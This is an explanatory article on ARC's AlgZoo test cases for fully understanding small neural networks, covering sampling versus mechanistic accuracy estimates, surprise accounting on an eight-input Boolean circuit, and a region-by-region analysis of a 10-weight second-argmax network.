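# When a small neural network counts as fully understood, and why checking every case fails for deeper networks

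## What it could mean to understand a small network completely

A neural network computes a function using simple arithmetic. The function depends on numbers called weights, or parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody sets the weights by hand, so people can train a network that works well without knowing how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how networks work by analyzing their arithmetic. Much of the research in this field looks for partial explanations of very large language models. A smaller share looks for complete explanations of networks with a few dozen or a few hundred weights, which are small enough that people can check how good an explanation is.

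In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on keeping AI systems under human control, released *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases for fully understanding small networks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks on lists of numbers. The largest one that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 weights. The next one its researchers put serious effort into has 432, and they report that they failed to fully understand it. Both judgments depend on how full understanding is defined, and there are several possible definitions, some much easier to satisfy than others.

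### Neurons and linear regions

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*).

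Take a single neuron with two inputs, x₀ and x₁, and weights +1 and −1. Its output is ReLU(x₀ − x₁). When x₀ is the larger number the neuron is active, and its output is x₀ − x₁, an ordinary linear function. When x₁ is larger the output is 0, which is also a linear function, if a dull one. So the line x₀ = x₁ cuts the plane of possible inputs into two halves, and one linear formula holds on each. (Add x₁ to the output and the result is the larger of the two numbers, which is why ReLU neurons are handy for tasks about ranking.)

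A second neuron with the same inputs makes a second cut, dividing the plane into up to four pieces. Neurons in later layers make cuts that can bend where they cross earlier ones. The pieces can get complicated, but the formula on each one stays simple because the same neurons are active throughout the piece. Each active neuron passes its sum along unchanged and each inactive one contributes zero, so the network only multiplies by constants and adds. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the same neurons are active, so the network computes one fixed linear function on it. Exhaustive analysis, or brute force, means going through a network's behaviour region by region or input by input.

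### The second-argmax networks

The family of networks that ARC has studied longest has the task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC calls this the "2nd argmax". For the list 0.3, −1.2, 0.9, the answer is the first position, because 0.3 is the second-largest number.

The network M(d,n) handles lists of n numbers with d hidden neurons. It is recurrent, which means that it takes in the list one number at a time and updates the same d neurons at each step. Its weights form three matrices:

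- Wʰⁱ, of size d × 1, carries the current number into the hidden neurons.
- Wʰʰ, of size d × d, carries the hidden neurons' previous values into their next ones.
- Wᵒʰ, of size n × d, turns the final hidden values into n outputs.

The hidden values start at zero, h₀ = 0. For each number xₜ in the list, with t running from 0 to n − 1, the update is

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Wʰʰhₜ + Wʰⁱxₜ),

and after the last number the outputs are Wᵒʰhₙ. These outputs are called logits. There is one for each position in the list, and the network's answer is the position with the largest logit. Accuracy is the share of lists on which that answer is correct.

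The same Wʰʰ acts at every step, so a network that takes in ten numbers amounts to ten stacked layers with identical weights, and a longer list means a deeper network. The update has no added constants ("biases"), so doubling every number in the list doubles every logit and doesn't change the answer. Each linear region is therefore a wedge or cone with its tip at the origin.

Training minimised cross-entropy loss rather than directly maximising accuracy. This loss converts the logits into probabilities and penalises the network for giving the correct position a low one. Training also slightly favoured small weights. ARC notes the difference between loss and accuracy but sets it aside, since low loss and high accuracy are closely linked.

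The question for each network is why it is accurate on lists whose entries are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The entries can take any real value, so there are infinitely many lists and nobody can run them all. But each network has only finitely many linear regions, and its accuracy is a definite number, the probability that it answers correctly on a random list. Three of these networks come up again below.

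| Network | Weights: d + d² + nd | Accuracy | Accuracy of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(2,2) | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | all but about 1 list in 13,000 | 50% |
| M(4,3) | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | 33% |
| M(16,10) | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | 10% |

### What a claim of understanding might have to show

The most natural requirement is that a person can state the network's algorithm, but such a statement can leave the network's errors unexplained. For example, someone might say that M(16,10) keeps track of the largest and second-largest numbers so far and remembers their positions. This procedure is always right, but M(16,10) is wrong on nearly one list in twenty. Either the network does something else or it carries out this procedure imperfectly, and we can't tell from the description which is true or how often the network fails.

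The demand may also be too strict in another respect. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC expects that real explanations of networks will often be too complicated for people. They would be written in a formal language, may be as large as the network, and would serve as input for an algorithm. One can fairly object that an explanation nobody can read isn't what most people mean by understanding. ARC more or less concedes this, and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability".

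A tougher test is to build a network by hand from the explanation and see whether it works. This at least rules out explanations that are too vague to implement. ARC did this for lists of ten numbers, using features its researchers had spotted inside M(16,10), and the handmade network reached 99%. But it has 22 hidden neurons instead of 16, and ARC could find no counterpart in it for most of the trained network's neurons. The handmade network shows that the explanation describes a way to solve the task, but not that the trained network solves it that way. Its better performance is a reason to suspect that the two work differently.

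Interventions avoid this problem because they act on the trained network itself. For example, a researcher might predict what will happen if a certain neuron is fixed at zero, then fix it there and check. If the explanation is wrong about what the neuron does, the prediction will probably fail. But the researcher tests the altered network on particular lists, so any conclusion about other lists is a generalisation. Correct predictions about parts of the network also don't determine its overall score. A researcher can know that removing a neuron hurts performance, and even which positions are affected, without knowing why the intact network scores 95.3% rather than 90% or 99%.

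A proven lower bound on accuracy holds for the whole distribution of inputs, including lists nobody has tried, so it doesn't depend on generalising from tested cases. But ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, even when the interaction has nothing to do with how the network succeeds. Each possible interaction adds an error term that the proof must bound in the worst case, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. A proof can give a tight bound by going through every case, but it is then very long, while the very short proof that accuracy is at least 0% is worthless.

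ARC's own proposal requires an estimate of a network's accuracy, but not certainty. An explanation of why the network is accurate should let one deduce this estimate from the weights, and the estimate should be about as good as one obtained by running the network on random inputs. How demanding this standard is depends on how good the estimate from random inputs is.

### How well sampling works

A sampling estimate of accuracy comes from drawing N random lists, running the network on each and taking the fraction it gets right. If the true accuracy is p, each run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives a single run a variance of p(1−p). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N. The typical size of the error, known as the standard error, is the square root of that:

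standard error = √(p(1−p)/N).

For M(16,10), with p = 0.953, ten thousand runs give a standard error of about 0.0021, or a fifth of a percentage point. The formula doesn't include the number of weights in the network or the complexity of its regions. Each run takes more compute in a bigger network, but the number of runs needed for a given precision stays the same, which makes sampling very hard to outperform.

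Sampling has two weaknesses. Halving the error in its estimate takes four times as many runs, and it mostly misses rare events. M(2,2) errs on about one list in 13,000, so 13,000 runs will turn up one mistake on average, and quite possibly none. Estimating the error rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 1.3 million runs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls sampling essentially useless for probabilities well below 1/N, where N is the number of runs.

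### Induction and deduction

Sampling is inductive because it relies on the tested cases being representative of the rest. A mechanistic estimate is deductive and works from the network's weights and structure instead of generalising from sampled examples.

The single neuron from earlier shows the difference. Suppose we want the average of ReLU(x₀ − x₁) when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. We could draw ten thousand pairs and average the outputs, with a standard error of about 0.008. We could also calculate the average exactly. Since x₀ − x₁ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, the integral is 1/√π, or about 0.564. Wu and colleagues use the same comparison to motivate their work, since evaluating a closed form, when an integral has one, is far more efficient than sampling. A whole network rarely has a usable closed form, so a mechanistic estimate usually has to be approximate.

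ARC gives a stranger example, a function that takes a string of n bits (here n is the number of bits, not the length of a list) and so has 2ⁿ possible inputs. A crude argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output, and nothing else is known about the function's structure. An estimator computes the output on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. What should it return as the average over all inputs?

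If a hundred computed outputs are all 1, sampling estimates the average over all 2ⁿ inputs as 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, which is about one in ten million for n = 30, because it counts the hundred outputs and, without a structural reason to connect the rest with them, leaves the rest at the default of 0.

The mechanistic estimator deliberately ignores the samples. Its answer improves only when the explanation does, so the answer can be used to test the explanation. Sampling can show that there is some reason for the pattern, but not what the reason is. Ignoring the samples can seem perverse, because a hundred 1s out of a hundred is strong evidence, and if the function does always output 1, the mechanistic answer is about as wrong as it could be. ARC replies that in that case a short explanation should exist, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has been given that explanation.

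Holding to a presumption in this way sometimes makes an estimate more accurate. In an overview of its research, ARC considers the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ and scores each one +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. To estimate the average score by sampling, one checks m numbers and divides their total score by m. For the mechanistic estimate, one presumes that the scores balance out and that one number's score has no bearing on another's, then checks the same m numbers and divides their total by 2³⁰. Mathematicians have proved that the presumption of balance is correct here, so the mechanistic estimate stays very close to the true average, while the sampling estimate is typically off by around 1/√m.

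The mechanistic version would allow choosing the m numbers at random, but ARC forbids assuming that the unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. The ban also applies inside a network. If two neurons rise and fall together on a hundred sampled inputs, that doesn't justify treating them as correlated in general.

Exhaustive analysis therefore counts as mechanistic, because it leaves no unchecked cases to generalise to. Knowing a circuit's structure can also make exhaustive analysis feasible. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten affect the output. Anyone who knows this can find the exact average output with 1,024 checks instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Someone with time for only 512 checks would count those results and treat the remaining outputs as half ones and half zeros.

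ARC acknowledges that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its researchers feel confident about which methods qualify, but in a disputed case an outsider could rely only on their judgement.

The deductive approach does not currently work for large models. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, the centre's executive director, gives the example of maths problems drawn at random from a simple distribution. Running GPT-5.6 on these problems reveals its success rate, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

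### Error for a given amount of compute

A deduction can trade accuracy for speed. M(16,10) has ten positions to choose from, so one might estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights. ARC accepts this as a mechanistic estimate, "but a very crude one". A fair comparison of methods has to account for both error and compute, so ARC uses mean squared error versus compute, which compares the methods' average squared error for the same number of arithmetic operations.

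The calculation is easy for sampling. One run of M(16,10) takes 2,880 multiplications, 272 for each of the ten steps and 160 for the logits. Ten thousand runs take 28.8 million multiplications and give a mean squared error of p(1−p)/N, or about 0.0000045. Ten times the compute gives a tenth of the error. The 10% guess, which is the crudest deduction, takes no compute and has a squared error of 0.73. A single random run, scored as 0% or 100%, has a much lower mean squared error of 0.045.

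The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling on this measure, given suitable advice about the network's structure. ARC uses the same measure to judge a public contest, where entrants aim for the lowest mean squared error within a limit on computation. The contest uses networks with random weights because good estimates for trained networks are hard to get "even for tiny models".

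ARC requires a method to match sampling's mean squared error over many networks, because a guess can be accurate on a single network by luck. Suppose somebody guesses that M(16,10) is 95% accurate because 95 is a round number. The squared error is 0.000009, and sampling needs about 5,000 runs to do as well. The better way to get many networks is to train the same architecture repeatedly from different random seeds, and AlgZoo includes five more networks of M(16,10)'s shape for this purpose. A way that takes less computation is to add random noise to the weights of one trained network and average the squared error over the noisy versions. The noise must be strong enough to change the network's accuracy significantly, because otherwise the guess of 95% would still have a low error.

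A method could pass this test and still be only a long list of separately checked cases. ARC's strictest criterion is meant to exclude that. It reserves "full understanding" for a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization. Total surprise is a score in bits for the coincidences that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained, and bits of optimization measure how strongly training selected the final weights. Roughly, the explanation may take no more bits than the selection it accounts for. For M(16,10), ARC would regard even matching sampling as "a major research breakthrough", and it expects full understanding to be harder.

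## A Boolean circuit with eight inputs: scoring an explanation in bits

ARC's strictest criterion compares total surprise with bits of optimization, which are both easier to understand in an example without training. In June 2024 Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, published a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Running it on every input proves this but doesn't explain why.

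The circuit has a top half and a bottom half with the same layout, and both receive the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two more gates combine the results, and a seventh combines their outputs. A fifteenth gate combines the two halves' results to produce the circuit's output. Any wire leading into a gate may carry a NOT.

### From 256 bits to 23

The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have 10. Surprise accounting scores an explanation by adding two such quantities:

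total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term covers the coincidences the explanation relies on, such as a gate happening to be of the right type. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is for someone who has the explanation. ARC compares the two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but unlike those, both terms are in bits and can be added.

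With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as uncertain as a coin flip and takes one bit to specify. The total is 0 bits for the explanation plus 256 bits for the outputs, or one bit for each case a brute-force proof has to check.

A very simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR. If AND and OR are equally likely, noticing this costs 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the total becomes

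1 + 256 log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

One observation removes more than half of the surprise, although it proves nothing, since many circuits with a final OR gate sometimes output FALSE.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs of wires that bring in the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In the seven later pairs, including the two wires into the final gate, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. That makes 15 yes-or-no observations, which take 15 bits, in addition to the 1 bit for the OR gate.

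To see their effect, suppose two wires with values a and b enter a gate in the top half. Their counterparts carry the opposite values into the matching gate in the bottom half. We haven't looked at the gate types yet, so we average over the four combinations. If both gates are ORs, both outputs are TRUE whenever a and b differ, which is half the time. In the other three combinations, the outputs are never both TRUE. The average probability that both are TRUE is therefore 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, compared with 1/4 for two unrelated outputs. Each output is TRUE half the time on average, so the correlation between them is (1/8 − 1/4)/(1/4) = −0.5.

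Each further layer halves the correlation again, which ARC leaves as an exercise. Write TRUE as +1 and FALSE as −1. When a gate's inputs agree, its output is their common value, whatever the type of gate. When they disagree, the output is +1 for an OR and −1 for an AND, which averages to 0. So the output is (a + b)/2 on average over gate types. Since a and b depend on different inputs, a correlation of c between counterpart wires becomes (c + c)/4 = c/2 between the outputs. After three layers of gates, the two wires into the final OR have a correlation of −0.125. They are both FALSE with probability (1 − 0.125)/4 = 0.21875, so the final gate outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125, and the total is

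16 + 256 log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

The 15 extra bits lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Someone who kept only the patterns that clearly improved the score might have thrown this one away and missed the full explanation.

The full explanation also uses the pattern that the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. Checking the seven pairs of gates takes 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b), and the same holds with AND and OR exchanged. The bottom half therefore computes the exact opposite of the top half. For every input, one half outputs TRUE, so the final OR does too. The remaining surprise is 0 bits, and the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

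Hilton knew from the start that the circuit always outputs TRUE. With a larger circuit, people might know only from sampling that at least 99% of inputs give TRUE. Hilton thinks the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one for this weaker fact, and it would also show that the remaining inputs give TRUE.

### When to stop looking for a better explanation

Usually nobody can tell whether a shorter explanation exists, but Hilton knew how he had made the circuit. For the top half, he randomly chose AND or OR for each of the seven gates and whether to put a NOT on each of their fourteen input wires. Then he copied it, negated the copy using De Morgan's laws and joined the two halves with an OR gate. A random bottom half would have matched all 21 choices with probability 2⁻²¹, which amounts to 21 bits. The final OR gate adds one bit and the agreement between its two input wires adds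 another, for a total of 23 bits.

ARC's stopping rule generalises this. If the total surprise of an explanation matches the amount of optimization used to produce the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Hilton's one reservation about his own example was that the construction might be redundant by accident.

It is redundant. De Morgan's laws let us move any NOT between two gates back towards the inputs, exchanging AND and OR in the gates it passes. This works for every circuit of this shape and doesn't change what the circuit computes, so the rewriting relies on no coincidence and adds no bits. (ARC treats a similar rewriting of its 10-parameter network as free.) Afterwards the only NOTs left are on the input wires. A complete proof then takes 16 bits, for observing that the eight pairs of input wires differ, that the seven pairs of gates differ and that the final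 gate is an OR.

We can also calculate how rare it is for a circuit of this shape to always output TRUE. After the rewriting, take a wire in the top half and its counterpart, and let t be the probability, over random circuits, that no input makes both FALSE. For the input wires t is 1/2, since exactly one of the two must have a NOT. For the outputs of a pair of gates, it depends on their types:

- If both are ORs (probability 1/4), at least one of the two pairs of wires feeding them must have the property, which has probability 2t − t².
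- If one is an AND and the other an OR (probability 1/2), both pairs of wires must have it, which has probability t².
- If both are ANDs (probability 1/4), some input always makes both outputs FALSE.

The new value of t is therefore t/2 + t²/4. Three layers of gates take it from 0.5 to 0.3125, then 0.181, then 0.098. The final gate has to be an OR, which reduces it to 0.049. So about one circuit in 20 always outputs TRUE, which amounts to only 4.3 bits.

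Finding a circuit that always outputs TRUE by drawing circuits at random would take about 20 tries. Hilton fixed far more than that selection would, because he made one half of the circuit the exact opposite of the other, and very few always-TRUE circuits have this property. His explanation has the right length if we measure optimization by how much he fixed. If we measure it by how rare the behaviour is, the explanation is about 19 bits too long for full understanding, even though it proves everything there was to prove.

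These figures also depend on the distribution from which we imagine drawing the circuit. The score of 256 bits comes from treating the outputs on different inputs as unrelated, which they aren't if one circuit in 20 is always TRUE. A reader asked Hilton why noticing the OR gate adds only 1 bit. He answered that he had considered only AND and OR gates, and that this choice was somewhat arbitrary. If XOR gates were equally likely, the same observation would add log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Hilton called the arbitrariness an obstacle to making surprise accounting formal, and said that ARC had not resolved it. ARC would like to allow explanations that rest on several such distributions, or on subjective ones that don't correspond to any precise prior.

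### Lookup tables and shorter descriptions

If a network has memorized a list of facts, the list might count as an explanation of its behaviour. ARC accepts such a lookup table when no other explanation has a lower total surprise. A table of the circuit's outputs fails this test because its total is 256 bits and another explanation's is 23. For a network trained to reproduce the results of 256 coin flips, no explanation is likely to score lower than the table, because no pattern connects the answers. Training had to put about 256 bits into the weights to get those answers right. The table doesn't show how the weights produce the answers, but a low score isn't meant to guarantee that an explanation is enlightening.

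The score closely resembles minimum description length, a principle for choosing between models of a dataset. That principle favours the model with the shortest total description, counting both the model and the data given the model. When a reader asked about the difference, Hilton replied that the two share a basic idea but solve different problems. Given the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs as data, minimum description length would select a much simpler circuit that always outputs TRUE, such as x₁ OR (NOT x₁) if it had to consist of gates. This describes the data perfectly but replaces the circuit we wanted to understand, whereas surprise accounting scores explanations of why the original circuit behaves as it does.

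ARC also likens the total to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models. In bits, up to a constant factor, the criterion is

(k/2) log₂ n + log₂(1/L),

where k is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of data points and L the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. With 256 data points every parameter costs 4 bits, whatever it does. In surprise accounting the cost of a check depends on how likely it was to succeed by chance. The classical theory of description length is also hard to carry over to neural networks, because it relies on an assumption that *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) calls invalid for them.

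Researchers who study language models also have to choose what to describe briefly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) discusses a method that looks for short descriptions of the parameters that matter each time the network runs. The paper treats these descriptions as a proxy for a short description of the computation itself, and notes that nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is.

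### Counting bits of optimization in a trained network

For a trained network, the natural distribution to draw from is the one used to randomly initialize its weights. If a fraction q of the weight settings drawn from it do at least as well as the trained network, then the number of bits of optimization is log₂(1/q). The obvious way to estimate q is to draw many settings and count those that do at least as well.

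This is feasible for very small networks. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (Yang, Arora and Bachmann, 2025) studied a network with nine parameters that computes XOR, which is TRUE when exactly one of two inputs is. It estimated how much of the parameter space has each loss value, and found simple random sampling sufficient. The most common settings had a loss near 0.5, where the network typically gets two of the four cases wrong. M(2,2) has only ten weights, but it may be harder, because ARC's explanation of it has a total surprise of around 40 bits. If good settings are as rare as that suggests, finding one would take about a trillion random draws.

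Finding rarer settings requires a targeted search. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, used the Wang–Landau algorithm on networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each loss. It accepts moves towards losses with few settings more readily than moves towards losses with many, and adjusts its estimates until it visits all losses about equally often. Since N weights have 2^N settings in total, the researchers could convert their relative estimates into absolute counts. If G settings do well enough, the bits of optimization are N − log₂ G. Checking every setting of even 100 weights, at one per nanosecond, would take more than 10¹³ years.

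Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, applied the algorithm to image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 such weights. Their longest run took 645 hours, nearly four weeks. To keep the work manageable, they covered only part of the range of accuracies, so they know the counts only relative to one another and can't convert any of them to bits.

They also compared networks trained by gradient descent with typical networks among all those that classify the training images perfectly. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, their basic network reached 58.7% accuracy on new images after gradient descent, while the typical perfect fit reached 28.5%. With 600 images, the figures were 88.5% and 75.0%. Gradient descent evidently doesn't pick at random among the settings that fit the training data, so the rarity of a perfect fit understates how selective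 training was, much as the rarity of always-TRUE circuits understates what Hilton fixed.

Ordinary weights can take a continuous range of values. For such weights, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained network and measure how far they can move the weights in random directions before the network's behaviour changes noticeably. They use these distances to estimate the probability that randomly drawn weights land in the surrounding region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they get about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), or about 1.2 billion bits.

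That figure is probably too high. The region is long in some directions and very narrow in most, so random directions tend to miss the long ones. The plain method typically gives a volume millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by using gradient information to favour the flatter directions, but say they still don't know how close their estimates are to the true volume. Their estimate is about 39 bits per weight. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits, and the bits of optimization should not exceed the bits in the weights. Part of the excess may arise because training moved weights to values that were very unlikely under the initial distribution.

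The method also differs slightly from what ARC needs because it looks for networks that behave like the trained one, rather than all networks that perform as well, and searches only around a single parameter setting. M(16,10) computes the same function under any of the 16! orderings of its hidden neurons. Leaving out the reordered copies could by itself raise the estimate by as much as 44 bits. Such overestimates make ARC's standard too lenient, because an explanation can pass with more surprise than the selection it accounts for.

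A less demanding approach uses the record of training. If a network predicts each example before learning from it, its total loss will usually exceed the finished network's loss on the same examples. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) shows that this excess, known as prequential regret, can give an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. However, the paper measures that length relative to the distribution of networks that training tends to produce, rather than to random initial weights. Also, an upper bound on the bits of optimization could show that an explanation is too long, but not that it is short enough. For M(2,2), ARC relies on an argument instead of a measurement, and claims only that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the optimization that went into the network.

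## The 10-parameter network: checking every linear region

M(2,2) takes two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller one. ARC used the weights to explain why the network errs on only about one list in 13,000, and to predict that rate without running the network on any list.

### Rescaling the neurons

The analysis begins by simplifying the weights. For any positive number s, ReLU(sz) is the same as s·ReLU(z), so we can shrink everything that flows into a neuron by some factor and enlarge everything that flows out of it by the same factor. The network's outputs don't change. An independent open-source library, candle-mi, includes code that does this for ARC's networks. Let sⱼ be the size of neuron j's input weight, ignoring its sign. The code then

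- divides neuron j's input weight by sⱼ, which leaves +1 or −1,
- multiplies the recurrent weight from neuron k to neuron j by sₖ/sⱼ,
- multiplies the output weights of neuron j by sⱼ.

This fails only if an input weight is zero, or so close to it that dividing is unsafe. In M(2,2) neither is, and the rescaled input weights are +1 for neuron 1 and −1 for neuron 2. We can write the recurrent matrix as

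Wʰʰ = ((−a, c), (b, −d)),

where the first row feeds neuron 1 and the second row feeds neuron 2. ARC found that a, b, c and d are all positive, that a and d are at most 1, and that b and c are at least 1.

There are also four output weights, but the answer depends only on which of the two logits is larger. Let Δ be the second logit minus the first. If u and v are the final values of neurons 1 and 2, then

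Δ = −Pu + Qv,

where P and Q are each a difference between two output weights. The signs of the output weights make both P and Q positive. When Δ is positive, the network answers that the second number is the smaller. So Δ should be positive whenever x₀ > x₁ and negative whenever x₁ > x₀.

### The six regions

After the network reads the first number, x₀, neuron 1 holds ReLU(x₀) and neuron 2 holds ReLU(−x₀). Neuron 1 stores the number if it is positive and neuron 2 stores its size if it is negative, so exactly one of them is active for any nonzero x₀.

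Suppose x₀ is positive. The neurons hold x₀ and 0, and the second number changes them to

u = ReLU(x₁ − ax₀), v = ReLU(bx₀ − x₁).

Neuron 1 is now active when x₁ is large compared with x₀, and neuron 2 when x₁ is small compared with x₀. Since a is no larger than b, at least one neuron is active unless there is an exact tie. Only neuron 2 is active when x₁ is below ax₀, only neuron 1 when x₁ is above bx₀, and both when x₁ is in between.

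If x₀ is negative, the neurons hold 0 and −x₀ after the first number, and the second number changes them to

u = ReLU(x₁ − cx₀), v = ReLU(dx₀ − x₁).

Because x₀ is negative, cx₀ is now the lower threshold and dx₀ the higher. These thresholds again give three regions, making six in all.

| First number | Second number | Active at the end | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ > 0 | x₁ < ax₀ | neuron 2 | Qbx₀ − Qx₁ |
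| x₀ > 0 | ax₀ < x₁ < bx₀ | both | (Pa + Qb)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ |
| x₀ > 0 | x₁ > bx₀ | neuron 1 | Pax₀ − Px₁ |
| x₀ < 0 | x₁ > dx₀ | neuron 1 | Pcx₀ − Px₁ |
| x₀ < 0 | cx₀ < x₁ < dx₀ | both | (Pc + Qd)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ |
| x₀ < 0 | x₁ < cx₀ | neuron 2 | Qdx₀ − Qx₁ |

Two neurons over two steps could be on or off in 2⁴ = 16 ways, the upper limit candle-mi gives for this network. Only six of these occur, because the first step allows only two combinations and the second only three.

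In the four regions where a single neuron is active at the end, the network is always right. For positive x₀, the order is ax₀ ≤ x₀ ≤ bx₀. In the first row of the table, x₁ is below all three, so Δ = Q(bx₀ − x₁) is positive, as it should be. In the third row, x₁ is above all three, so Δ = P(ax₀ − x₁) is negative, which is also correct. For negative x₀, the order is cx₀ ≤ x₀ ≤ dx₀. In the fourth row, x₁ is above all three, which makes Δ negative as required, and in the last row it is below all three, which makes Δ positive. This holds for any weights where a and d are at most 1, b and c are at least 1, and P and Q are positive.

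The two regions where both neurons are active are more delicate. Each contains half of the diagonal x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so Δ has to change sign exactly there. In the region with positive x₀, Δ is zero where

x₁ = x₀ (Pa + Qb)/(P + Q).

This is the diagonal only if Pa + Qb = P + Q, or

P(1 − a) = Q(b − 1).

The region with negative x₀ needs Pc + Qd = P + Q, or

P(c − 1) = Q(1 − d).

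On the diagonal, both neurons are active and push Δ in opposite directions. These conditions require the two pushes to cancel. For example, when a = d = 0.5, b = c = 1.5 and P = Q = 1, both conditions hold, and the network is right on every list without a tie. The list (1, 0.8) gives u = 0.3 and v = 0.7, so Δ is 0.4 and the network correctly picks the second position. If b is 1.501 instead, the network's boundary moves to x₁ = 1.0005x₀, and it gets the list (1, 1.0002) wrong.

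The derivation agrees with ARC's published region diagram. ARC writes Δ as a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ in every region and colours the regions by comparing a₀ with a₁. In the two blue regions a₀ is smaller, as in the third row of the table (coefficients Pa and P) and the last (Qd and Q). In the two green regions a₀ is larger, as in the first and fourth rows. The two yellow regions, where a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal, are the ones with both neurons active. The diagram also shows four boundaries at approximate positions between an axis and the diagonal, which are the lines with slopes a, b, c and d. The regions also meet along x₀ = 0, where the first number changes sign.

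### From a mismatch to an error rate

In the trained network, a₀ and a₁ agree in both yellow regions to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The boundary where the network changes its answer therefore has a slope that differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. The network errs only on lists in the two thin wedges between this boundary and the diagonal, where both numbers have the same sign and almost the same size.

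Since the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, their distribution looks the same in every direction from the origin. The probability that a list falls in a wedge is just the wedge's angle divided by the full circle, 2π. Near a slope of 1, changing the slope by a small amount ε turns the line by about ε/2. Each wedge has an angle of about 2⁻¹², and the two together have about 2⁻¹¹. The error rate is therefore about

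2⁻¹¹/(2π) = 1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1/13,000,

which ARC reports is very close to the rate measured by running the network.

The mismatch of 1 part in 2¹¹ is a rounded figure, but someone who has the weights doesn't need to round. Write the two slopes as

S₊ = (Pa + Qb)/(P + Q), S₋ = (Pc + Qd)/(P + Q).

The exact error rate is then

(|arctan S₊ − π/4| + |arctan S₋ − π/4|)/(2π).

Evaluating the formula takes perhaps twenty arithmetic operations and two arctangents, and the only error comes from the computer's rounding. Running the network once takes 16 multiplications, so the full calculation takes about as much computation as one or two runs, not counting the work of finding the formula.

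Sampling is much slower at this. It takes about 39,000 random lists to have a 95% chance of seeing one error, and one error is too few to estimate the rate well. We can also compare the methods by squared error. If someone checks only that the yellow coefficients are nearly equal and estimates the accuracy as 100%, the estimate is off by 1/13,000. Sampling needs about 13,000 runs, or about 200,000 multiplications, to have a typical error that small. ARC puts the number of samples in the tens of thousands. Deduction clearly beats sampling on this network. It also identifies which lists the network gets wrong, whereas sampling would reveal this only after finding many errors.

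### Counting 40 bits of surprise

Because the calculation is essentially exact, ARC counts close to 0 bits for what the explanation leaves unexplained. The rest of the surprise comes from these checks:

- the signs of all ten weights, for 10 bits,
- whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size, for 4 bits,
- which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each blue and green region, for 4 bits,
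- that a₀ and a₁ agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹ in each yellow region, for 11 bits each, or 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits. Rescaling adds no bits because it works for any weights except input weights of zero. Deriving the shape of the regions adds none either, because it uses only the signs and sizes already counted.

This count is somewhat too high, because the four comparisons in the blue and green regions can't come out any other way once the sizes are known. In the first row of the table, for instance, a₀ is Qb and a₁ is Q, so a₀ is larger whenever b is larger than 1. ARC describes the surprise of an explanation as the number of times it worked out "for no apparent reason", so comparisons with a known reason shouldn't count. Dropping these four leaves 36 bits.

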